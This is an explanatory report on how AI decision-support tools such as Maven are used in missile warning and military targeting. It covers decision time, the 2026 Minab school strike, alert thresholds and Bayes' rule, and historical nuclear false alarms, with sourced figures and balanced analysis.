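# AI Decision Support in Military Warning and Targeting: Ambiguous Alerts, Conflicting Outputs and Hidden Reasoning

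## What do AI decision-support systems do in military warning and targeting?

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments, rankings or recommendations to a person who decides. Armed forces use these systems for warning, which means finding out whether an attack, especially a missile attack, is under way, and for targeting, which means choosing what to strike and with which weapon. In both, satellites, radars, drones and intercepted signals provide more data than any staff can review, and the people in charge often have little time to decide.

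*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces AI decision support back at least to the American air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis, which in the 1980s ran "expert systems" built from hand-written rules. The study finds no agreed definition of the modern systems and offers a working one with six functions. They take in and organise data of every sort, generate information suited to a particular user, let users build their own displays, automate some of the steps that follow a decision, share one body of knowledge among many people, and connect directly to existing systems so that nobody has to retype data. Such a system is closer to a shared map, database and message service with several AI models running inside it than to an image-recognition program.

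### From a launch to a decision

Suppose an infrared sensor on a satellite detects a hot plume rising from another country's territory. Software at a ground station separates the plume from sunlit cloud and other background heat, and turns a series of readings into a track, which is a moving point with a speed and a direction. Fusion software then matches the satellite's track with radar returns and other reports, so that several readings of one object become one entry on a screen.

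After an alert, operators have to assess whether the object is real, whether it is a missile, where it will land, and whether its launch is an attack. A test flight and an attack can produce much the same exhaust plume. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an analysis for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch but still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether the launch is a threat.

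The next step after the assessment depends on the kind of warning. In conventional missile defence, officers decide whether to fire interceptors, which are expensive and scarce, and which incoming objects to target. In nuclear warning, the assessment travels up through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the sensors, links, people and procedures a state uses to detect attack and control its nuclear weapons. Military staffs prepare war plans in advance so that they can quickly give the national leader a set of options. In the United States, only the president or a lawful successor can authorise nuclear use.

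AI can be used at every step before that last one. A model can check whether a sensor is faulty, distinguish missiles from other objects, merge tracks, attach a confidence score to an alert, or rank the options. Errors early in the chain are the hardest to catch, because everyone at later steps works from the merged data and few will recheck the raw readings.

### From a video frame to a strike

Targeting follows similar steps, usually with more time and far more cases. It might start with a single frame of drone video showing a vehicle under trees. The best-known system for this work is Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform that Palantir built for the US military. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, which draws on Palantir's public demonstrations, Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources. Image-recognition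 models trained on millions of labelled pictures draw yellow boxes around potential targets. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones.

Once software has marked a vehicle on a screen, analysts still have to establish what it is, exactly where it is, who might be near it and whether striking it serves the commander's aims. Officers call this target development, and at the end of it they nominate the target for a strike. Planners then work out which munition would produce the wanted effect, a step called "weaponeering", and allocate an aircraft, a battery or a ship to deliver it. Maven's "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" proposes a weapon and a platform for each target. A commander approves or refuses the strike. Software can then format and transmit the order, and after the strike analysts assess the damage, which produces new data for the next round.

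American planners run these stages for air strikes as a fixed daily routine, the joint air tasking cycle, which needs 72 hours of lead time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied where AI could help and concluded that writing the software would be easier than getting the data it needs. Individual units keep much of that data in slide decks and home-made spreadsheets that no central system can read. The software can only rank aircraft whose status has reached the database, and an officer looking at the ranking may have no way to tell which aircraft are missing.

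### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system only gives advice, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks a target without further human action. Companies and governments rely on this distinction when describing their systems. Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story. American officials describe their newer tools the same way.

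Whether a system advises people or triggers action depends on the procedure around the software as much as on the software itself. Patriot and Aegis could engage incoming aircraft and missiles automatically, but only when their operators switched that mode on. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a tool that would issue alerts about space and missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Military Times, 2026) reported that DIU wants the alerts to serve "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated" workflows. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the action goes ahead unless a supervisor steps in. In an automated workflow, the alert passes straight to another machine. One command post could therefore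 treat an alert as advice, while another lets the same alert from the same model trigger an action.

Having a human in the loop determines who must give approval, but not how much that person knows or has time to check. Most of the disputes about rules for human control are about this second issue.

### Software that labels and software that writes

Three generations of technology are now in use, often within one product. The oldest follows rules that people wrote, such as raising a flag when a reading passes a set value. Engineers can read the rules and trace any output back to them.

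A classifier learns from examples. Given thousands of labelled images of launchers and lorries, it finds patterns that separate them and then labels new images, usually with a score. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the record of a workshop held that February, groups classifiers under "predictive AI", together with software that forecasts events or spots anomalies. Testers can measure how often a classifier errs by running it on images whose contents they already know. The measured error rate is no longer a reliable guide when conditions in the field differ from those in the test, for example because of new camouflage or a different season. Specialists call this change distribution shift.

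Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, are a form of "generative AI" that produces text. When asked about the last day's events, a language model returns paragraphs, and its mistakes differ from a classifier's. It may invent a detail, leave something out or repeat a doubtful report as settled, and no single score covers all of these errors.

Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, described decision-support tools used at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Data scientists on the operations floor built about 33 small applications in two weeks. One found and summarised State Department cables that might affect the command's access to bases and airspace. Another summarised the previous 24 hours for the commander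 in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken four or five people hours. About half of the tools were still in use in the autumn. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* relays the same details, but they all come from one official's account in one interview. They also concern logistics, where a bad summary does less harm than it would in targeting.

Classifiers and language models increasingly use each other's output. For example, a classifier might mark a shape as a launcher with a score of 70 per cent, and a language model drafting the morning's report might describe it as "a launcher at the northern site". The sentence reads well but omits the classifier's uncertainty, even though nobody decided to remove it.

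### Terms for error and trust

A false alarm is a warning of an attack that is not happening, and a miss is a failure to warn of one that is. Designers can usually reduce misses by making a detector more sensitive, but this causes more false alarms. Similar errors occur in targeting, where analysts may list a civilian lorry as a launcher or fail to list a real launcher.

People show automation bias when they accept a machine's output despite other available evidence that should have raised doubt. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop pointed to a large literature on it, including cases in which people followed a machine's instructions despite obvious reasons not to. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, discounting a machine's output more than its record warrants. This can also do harm, because an officer who has learned to ignore a system will ignore its correct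 warnings too.

### What armed forces use in late 2026

The United States publishes more about its systems than other countries do, which skews any survey towards American systems. Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to label objects in drone footage. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven Smart System in August 2020. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the test did not go especially well, but by 2022 the corps had built its targeting around the system.

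The number of Maven users has grown quickly since then. The agency then in charge of Maven counted 20,000 active users in 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and at more than 100,000 by September. Mazol linked the increase to the war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that war. In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of September, a status that brings stable long-term funding. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October.

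Not all of these people pick targets. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists supply, force readiness and budget data among Maven's newer uses, and cites Stanley's estimate that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. The user count measures how much the military depends on one platform, not how many strikes began with an AI recommendation, which the Pentagon has not published.

GenAI.mil is a separate portal that has given American military staff access to commercial language models since December 2025. It started with Google's Gemini and added Grok and ChatGPT in August 2026. Mazol said on 22 September that 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used it and that about half a million did so nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A day later Stanley spoke of up to two million users a week, according to MeriTalk's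 *Pentagon Official*. At least one of these figures must be imprecise, since weekly users cannot outnumber total users, and Mazol's is the more specific. The portal is mainly for office work, but it is relevant to warning and targeting because Mazol also said that the department will put such models on its secret and top-secret networks, where analysts write intelligence assessments. Separately, Reuters reported that Maven already uses a language model, Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon has since labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over safeguards.

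A strategy memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 underlies the expansion. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War, and since a September order its officials write "super intelligence" instead of AI.) In the memo, the Department of War (2026) sets up seven flagship projects and requires vendors' latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. A board that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

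Agent Network, one of the seven projects, is a straightforward example of decision support. According to the memo, it ranges "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The project started on 25 June, and its first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The official announcement, Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, rules out autonomous target selection and promises rigorous testing, but contains no test results.

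Less is publicly known about other countries' systems. NATO acquired a version of Maven in 2025. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that journalists and researchers have documented Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and that China is experimenting with decision support at both the tactical and strategic levels. These systems differ a great deal, but all use software and AI models to sift intelligence from many sources to support decisions, most often about targets.

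### What is known about nuclear systems

Much less is public about AI in nuclear warning than about the conventional uses described above. The best single source is the Federation of American Scientists' workshop, which brought together 30 people from government, universities and think tanks. They broadly agreed that AI is already part of nuclear command and control, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Most of this AI is rule-based software, the oldest kind, which is used, for instance, to combine data from several command centres for tactical warning. The United States is probably exploring machine learning as well, but the participants were unsure whether it is considering generative AI for these systems.

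The workshop was unclassified and its record names no products, so it supports a claim about functions and little more. According to the record, much of the American nuclear command system is too old to run modern AI, which is a practical reason to expect slow change. The participants counted early warning among the lower-stakes uses of AI and saw more danger in planning, targeting and decision support. That ranking makes sense for software that only merges data streams under fixed rules, but it would be hard to defend for a learned model that determines which tracks are real, because a false alarm would begin with an error at that step.

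In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. The software is meant to reduce false tracks. Agahi describes this work along with two ideas from other researchers. One is to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and the other is to monitor sensor readings for patterns that suggest a broken instrument. The second idea addresses a known problem, since technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

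The alert tool that DIU requested in September 2026 belongs on the same list. In its call to companies, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, DIU says that existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart. It wants results on screen within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two, along with transparent reasoning, confidence scores and a record of where the data came from. Offers were due on 24 September. The call sets requirements for a prototype and covers space and missile threats in general, without mentioning nuclear command. The tool could still come to be used there, since the next generation of nuclear command systems will share more of its infrastructure with conventional forces.

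Other uses are speculative, such as AI that predicts an adversary's next move for a president or recommends a response. A few analysts have argued for handing part of the nuclear decision to automated systems. There is no public evidence that any American system does these things. The workshop's specialists had little public information about China, but they observed that Beijing and Washington each assume the other is pursuing nuclear uses of AI. Some participants worried about what such guesses could lead to in a crisis if one side came to believe that the other had connected its warning sensors directly to its launchers.

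## Does AI give commanders more time or less?

Faster analysis saves commanders some minutes, and how they use them depends largely on what sets their deadline. In nuclear warning, the deadline is set by missiles already in flight, while in most conventional targeting the attacking force sets its own by deciding how many targets to hit and how soon.

### The time budget of a nuclear warning

A long-range missile launched from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). A missile from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in half that time. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that the submarine missiles of their day could fly a low path and hit bomber bases up to about 2,000 kilometres away. Such an attack might leave barely enough time for the bombers to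 take off.

Planners use the term "launch under attack" for firing land-based missiles before an incoming attack destroys them. To do this, the United States would have to detect the attack, assess it, decide and launch within the 30 minutes. The table lists the steps for an attack by Russian land-based missiles, as set out by Bruce Blair, an expert on American nuclear command, in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), and adds what limits the pace of each step.

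| Minutes after launch | What happens | What limits the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the hot plume | The missile's flight |
| 1–4 | Warning teams assess the data and report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | Analysis |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and bring advisers onto a call | Communications |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options | Talking and listening |
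| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and warning teams confirm the attack | The missile's flight |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates | Human judgement |
| 17–20 | The president chooses an option and proves their identity, and the Pentagon sends the order | Procedure |
| 20–27 | Crews authenticate the order and launch the land-based missiles | Procedure |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode on American territory | The missile's flight |

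Estimates of the president's share of this time differ. The Congressional Research Service puts it at less than 10 minutes, and Blair's timeline allows about seven. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, puts it at two or three minutes at best. His figure is lower partly because he counts only the time spent weighing options, while the Research Service includes the time needed to absorb the briefing.

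Blair's schedule is too long for a submarine attack. A first warhead arriving after 15 minutes would explode two minutes before the president was due to choose. Staff would presumably skip or shorten steps, and the consultations are the easiest to shorten.

### Which minutes AI could save

Software can speed up the steps in which people analyse or explain something. On Blair's timeline these are the three-minute initial assessment and the one-minute briefing, so making both instant would save only about four of the 30 minutes. AI cannot make a missile rise above a radar's horizon sooner, and it can do little about the five minutes spent finding the president and connecting advisers, some of whom, Blair notes, fail to join the call in time even in exercises.

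To guard against false alarms, officials assess an attack as a viable threat only after two independent sources confirm it, according to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered from the Institute for Defense Analyses. The sources must rely on different physical principles, such as infrared light and radar, which is why officials wait for the radars. If AI cut the first assessment from three minutes to a few seconds, the president could be on the line at minute six instead of minute nine, but the radars would still report between minutes 10 and 15. The extra three minutes would help the president assemble advisers and review options, but would do little to establish whether the warning was true.

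Chambers and colleagues saw more to gain from using AI before any launch. During the Cold War, watch teams across the American government followed the daily routine of Soviet nuclear forces so they would notice any departure from it. That practice has since weakened. AI is well suited to comparing large volumes of imagery and signals with a normal pattern, and it might provide hours or days of extra notice. But signs of preparation are much more ambiguous than a rocket plume, and the same movements can mean an exercise, a bluff or an attack.

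The study also recommended better ways of presenting information to a president. In 2019, advisers in the most urgent cases would still have described the attack over a voice or video link, without the kind of visual aids that hurricane forecasters give presidents. The Air Force was already developing a decision-support tool to fill this gap. With a clearer display, the president would spend less of the available time working out what the briefers meant, though the total time would stay the same.

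Meanwhile, newer weapons are reducing the time available. Chambers and colleagues warned that advanced cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring vehicles may give less warning than ballistic missiles, and Blair expected stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast to reach their targets undetected. Better software may therefore only recover the minutes lost to these weapons.

### How firm the nuclear deadline is

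Chambers and colleagues stress that a president can take as long as needed to decide, even beyond the 30 minutes, and that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch under attack. Submarines on patrol would survive a first strike, and bombers could leave their bases. Only the land-based missiles sit in fixed silos, and the pressure to use them would be high only if a massive attack seemed likely to destroy them. Chambers and colleagues call that extremely unlikely. They worried more that a president who feared losing contact with the forces might order a launch while the links still worked.

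Some analysts outside government would drop the option to launch promptly. According to the Congressional Research Service, they argue that a president without it would have to wait for better information, and they point to several false warnings during the Cold War. Defenders of the option reply that the president is already free to wait, and that having both choices strengthens deterrence. Chambers and colleagues sided with the defenders, but their main recommendations also included the survival of forces and command links. A government confident that it can retaliate after an attack can wait for hours. Faster analysis would add a few minutes at most, so AI affects nuclear decision time much less than submarines and hardened communications do.

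### Time to deliberate or time to act

Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI might give a president more time and better information for a more prudent decision if it detected an attack sooner and combined the intelligence faster than a human staff. He says a staff may need only a few minutes longer than the software, but those minutes matter a lot in this setting. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, also thinks that AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate, but worries that operators may have neither the time nor the information to challenge a wrong output. They would then need some of the time saved on analysis to check the results.

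In the nuclear case, there is some reason to expect leaders to use spare minutes to think. Faster software doesn't change when the missiles arrive, and, as Vaddi points out, leaders have very strong reasons to avoid using nuclear weapons. An early alert could still produce an early decision if officials wrote the procedure so that every later step also happened sooner.

Conventional commanders often want to use the time AI saves to act sooner rather than deliberate longer. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools help leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", as quoted in The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* (2026). Commanders have a sound military reason to act quickly. A mobile missile launcher may drive away within the hour, and an officer who deliberates too long loses the chance to hit it and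 may have to face its missiles.

Speed also tends to increase the number of strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that AI has made the XVIII Airborne Corps's artillery so responsive that its units will quickly run out of ammunition unless the Army speeds up resupply too. That would happen only if the gunners used the time they saved to fire more.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) bases a legal argument on this tendency. The laws of war allow armed forces to attack lawful military targets but do not require them to. Armies leave many such targets alone, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they cannot find and strike them all. Shereshevsky's example compares a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day. If AI removes this limit on capacity, destruction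 could rise to the legal maximum even if every strike were lawful. Shereshevsky presents this as theory, not a finding, and leaves open whether states in a bitter urban war would have caused as much destruction without AI.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The best public measurements of how much time AI saves come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of US Air Force experiments in conventional battle planning held in 2025. In DASH 2, seven teams of programmers had two weeks to build tools that match a weapon system to a known target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone, with similar accuracy.

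Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, was more guarded. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he said the software took 10 seconds and a person took 16 minutes, but that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Some relied on infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) put the speed advantage at about 400 to one, but Claude's figures give roughly 100 to one. He expected that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

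DASH 3, in September 2025, used harder problems, such as planning a long-range strike together with its refuelling, cyber support and air-defence suppression. People took about 19 minutes to produce a plan, and 48 per cent of their options were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable. Henley (2026) reported these results for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

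The comparison favours the software because it sets the best machine's 97 per cent against 48 per cent for people in general. The project's leader, Colonel John Ohlund, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the organisers had also chosen problems outside the operators' normal training and given them one hour. The simulation could not fully model weather, which had led some of the software to make mistakes in the previous round, so staff announced events such as airfield closures by hand. The experiments still leave little doubt that software can draft a plan many times faster than a crew can, and the best software was also more reliable on unfamiliar problems.

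An officer who receives a draft in 10 seconds instead of 16 minutes could spend 15 minutes examining it and finish no later than before. DASH 2 also showed that this time can easily be lost when a tool produces too many drafts to check. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem. At one minute each, one officer would need 100 hours to check 6,000 solutions. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time before a correction that would have raised the figure above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, about 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be faulty. In practice, officers would not read them all and would depend on the software to rank them.

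### Twenty people and a thousand targets

The best-known figure for AI's effect on targeting measures staff rather than time. In 2022, 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven Smart System to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. The figure comes from an earlier study by their centre and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. A commander could move the freed staff to other jobs, have them examine each target more closely or have them process more targets.

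In the war with Iran, American commanders processed more targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the opening American and Israeli assault struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, with help from Maven, and that the total reached 13,000 after a month. The Pentagon's AI chief gave the same total for 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The first day's count was about three times that average.

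At a pace of 1,000 targets a day, reviewers would receive one target every 86 seconds on average. The time available to review each target equals the number of reviewers multiplied by the length of the period, divided by the number of targets. Twenty reviewers working in parallel without rest would therefore have about 29 minutes per target. Working 12-hour shifts would reduce that to about 14 minutes, and also requiring two people to examine every target would reduce it to about seven.

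This calculation is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different settings. The 20 people served one Army corps, while the 1,000 targets were spread across a whole theatre of war, where Central Command had a much larger staff. Planners had also prepared the first day's targets beforehand, so the rate of strikes doesn't show how fast targets were reviewed. The calculation does show how quickly cutting staff can cancel out the time saved. At the same pace, 2,000 reviewers would each have had 48 hours per target.

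Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that armed forces are using these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Küsters and Conradie (2026) add in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* that accurate identification is of little use if people have to process so many targets so quickly that they have no time to catch the errors. Both criticisms concern how commanders use the software, and a commander could address them by setting a lower daily number of targets.

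### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest public account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. UN and Iranian officials initially reported 168 or more deaths. The newspaper says the strike killed more children than any other American targeting error this century.

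The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, less than 100 yards from a naval installation that the Guards still used. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images dates the wall between them to 2013–2016, and that Reuters found the school had its own website. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and held that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

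The evidence about the cause is weaker and comes mostly from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. They told the Los Angeles Times that several smaller failures had combined. American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The uncorrected entry went into Maven with other potential targets and came out among the recommended targets for the first day.

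The officials said the administration's demand for an overwhelming first strike left less time to finalise targets. They also said that in earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, staff used Maven to do much of that work in several minutes. The officials could not explain why some Central Command personnel also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence.

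The command did not use the hours it saved on the lists for extra checks, and it had lost people who might have made them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine, though not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have revealed the school.

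Former military officials quoted by Military Times blamed people, not AI, because people had maintained the outdated data, which is a fair point about where the error began. The error had stayed in the database for years while analysts worked at a slower pace, so more time alone might not have exposed it. Someone might have caught it in a few minutes by checking a recent satellite image, but only if they had been assigned to do so. The compressed schedule made such a check less likely, though the public evidence cannot establish that the schedule decided the outcome.

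Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Accounts differ on the role of Anthropic's Claude within Maven. Military Times describes it as ranking targets and drafting legal justifications, whereas a source told CBS News that it mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports and that people still directed the targeting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision. He did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school on its own.

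The Pentagon has released almost nothing. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. Cooper promised Congress transparency in May. By September, the officials said the investigation had been all but complete for several months, while the Pentagon's spokesperson said only that it was continuing. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the results would be published after the 3 November elections at the earliest. O'Connor found the results still unpublished on 26 November, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

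Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions have already caught some anomalies. They use the software's speed to check targets, but neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published how many bad targets the functions find or miss.

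## How much should an ambiguous alert be believed?

Extra minutes help only if officers know how much to trust an alert. How much they should trust it depends on how often the detector raises false alarms, how often it misses real attacks, and how likely an attack was before the alert arrived. In nuclear warning, engineers can measure some of the detector's errors, but nobody can measure the likelihood of an attack.

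### The alert threshold

A detector usually scores each reading by how closely it resembles a missile, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. American infrared satellites, for example, compare a hot spot with the recorded signatures of earlier launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar, so harmless events and missiles can get the same score. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, called this balance "a continuing problem". Engineers face the same trade-off in conventional targeting.

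Only a detector that separates the two groups of scores more clearly can reduce both errors at once. This is the main technical argument for using AI in missile warning.

During the Cold War the United States chose sensitive detectors and relied on people to sort the results. Duty officers at four command posts discussed unusual readings in calls known as missile display conferences. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms, none of them an attack, went up to the next level, the threat assessment conference, which brings in senior figures such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

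### Bayes' rule and a single alert

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack once an alert has arrived:

P(attack | alert) = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here d is the detection rate, the share of real attacks that set off an alert; f is the false-alarm rate, the share of occasions without an attack that set off an alert; and b is the base rate. The fraction is true alerts divided by all alerts.

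The chance that an alert signals a real attack depends on the base rate of attacks as well as on the detector's accuracy. For example, a detector with a detection rate of 99 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent might be used on ten million occasions. If the base rate is 1 in 100,000, there will be 100 attacks. The detector will catch 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so an alert means about a 1 per cent chance of attack. If the base rate is 1 in 100, there will be 100,000 attacks. The same detector will raise 99,000 true alerts and 9,900 false ones, so an alert means about a 91 per cent chance of attack.

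The table shows what happens to these results when engineers move the threshold.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of attack after an alert, base rate 1 in 100,000 | Chance of attack after an alert, base rate 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Middle | 99% | 0.1% | 1% | 91% |
| High | 90% | 0.01% | 8% | 99% |

A high threshold makes each alert more credible, but the detector then misses one attack in ten. When attacks are very rare, an alert is still far more likely to be a false alarm than a real attack, even at a high threshold.

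All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody knows the true base rate, because no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of American warning systems, therefore treats probability as a degree of belief rather than an observed frequency, and names the thin evidence behind the estimates as one of the method's main problems.

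The American record at least shows that the example's numbers are not absurd. It includes four serious false alarms in some 3,850 conferences, or about 1 in 1,000, which matches the example's false-alarm rate. At that period's pace of roughly 2,600 conferences a year, a base rate of 1 in 100,000 per conference would mean a nuclear attack about every 40 years. The decades without an attack are consistent with that rate, but also with a far lower one.

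A base rate of 1 in 100 could apply only during a short, severe crisis. The false-alarm rate would probably rise then too, because both sides would be moving forces and perhaps jamming each other's sensors. If it rose tenfold, to 1 per cent, the chance of attack after an alert would fall from 91 per cent to 50 per cent.

Officers can act on an alert without believing it. If the chance of attack is 1 per cent, it may be prudent to start the engines of nuclear bombers, since the crews can switch them off again, but launching missiles on the same evidence would be indefensible.

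### False alarms on record

In several of the best-documented false alarms, a sensor picked up something real and the system misread it. The American warning radar at Thule in Greenland began operating on 30 September 1960. Five days later it received echoes from the moon, which the system mistook for a potential missile threat. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a declassified history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, reports that the system predicted no impact points. Strategic Air Command, the bomber force's headquarters, and NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, both treated the alarm as false. The history does not record how long that took.

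*The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives a more dramatic version, in which the radar reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. The declassified account does not include that figure. Even if the figure is genuine, it is very unlikely to have been the probability of an attack, because a radar has no information about the base rate of attacks.

The words "high confidence" caused a similar difficulty on 3 October 1979. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), a memo by White House military aide William Odom, describes a conference call at four that morning. One of three radars on the West Coast had indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The object was an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Odom listened to NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system, and wondered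 how to use the four or five minutes left. NORAD was vouching for its equipment, which is different from estimating the chance of an attack. No second radar confirmed the track, and as the predicted time of impact passed, the duty officer decided not to bring in the defence secretary.

Sunlight probably caused the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983. A satellite system that had entered service that year reported one American missile launch, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that high clouds over a missile field in Montana could have reflected the sun straight into the satellite's sensors. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that checked such warnings, judged the report false in less than five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. An alert had already gone automatically to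 the general staff. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today.

Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. In terms of Bayes' rule, a report of five launches was much more likely to come from a faulty system than from a real first strike. This counted against the alert even though political tension was high in 1983. The argument was good, but it relied on an assumption about American strategy that Petrov could not check that night.

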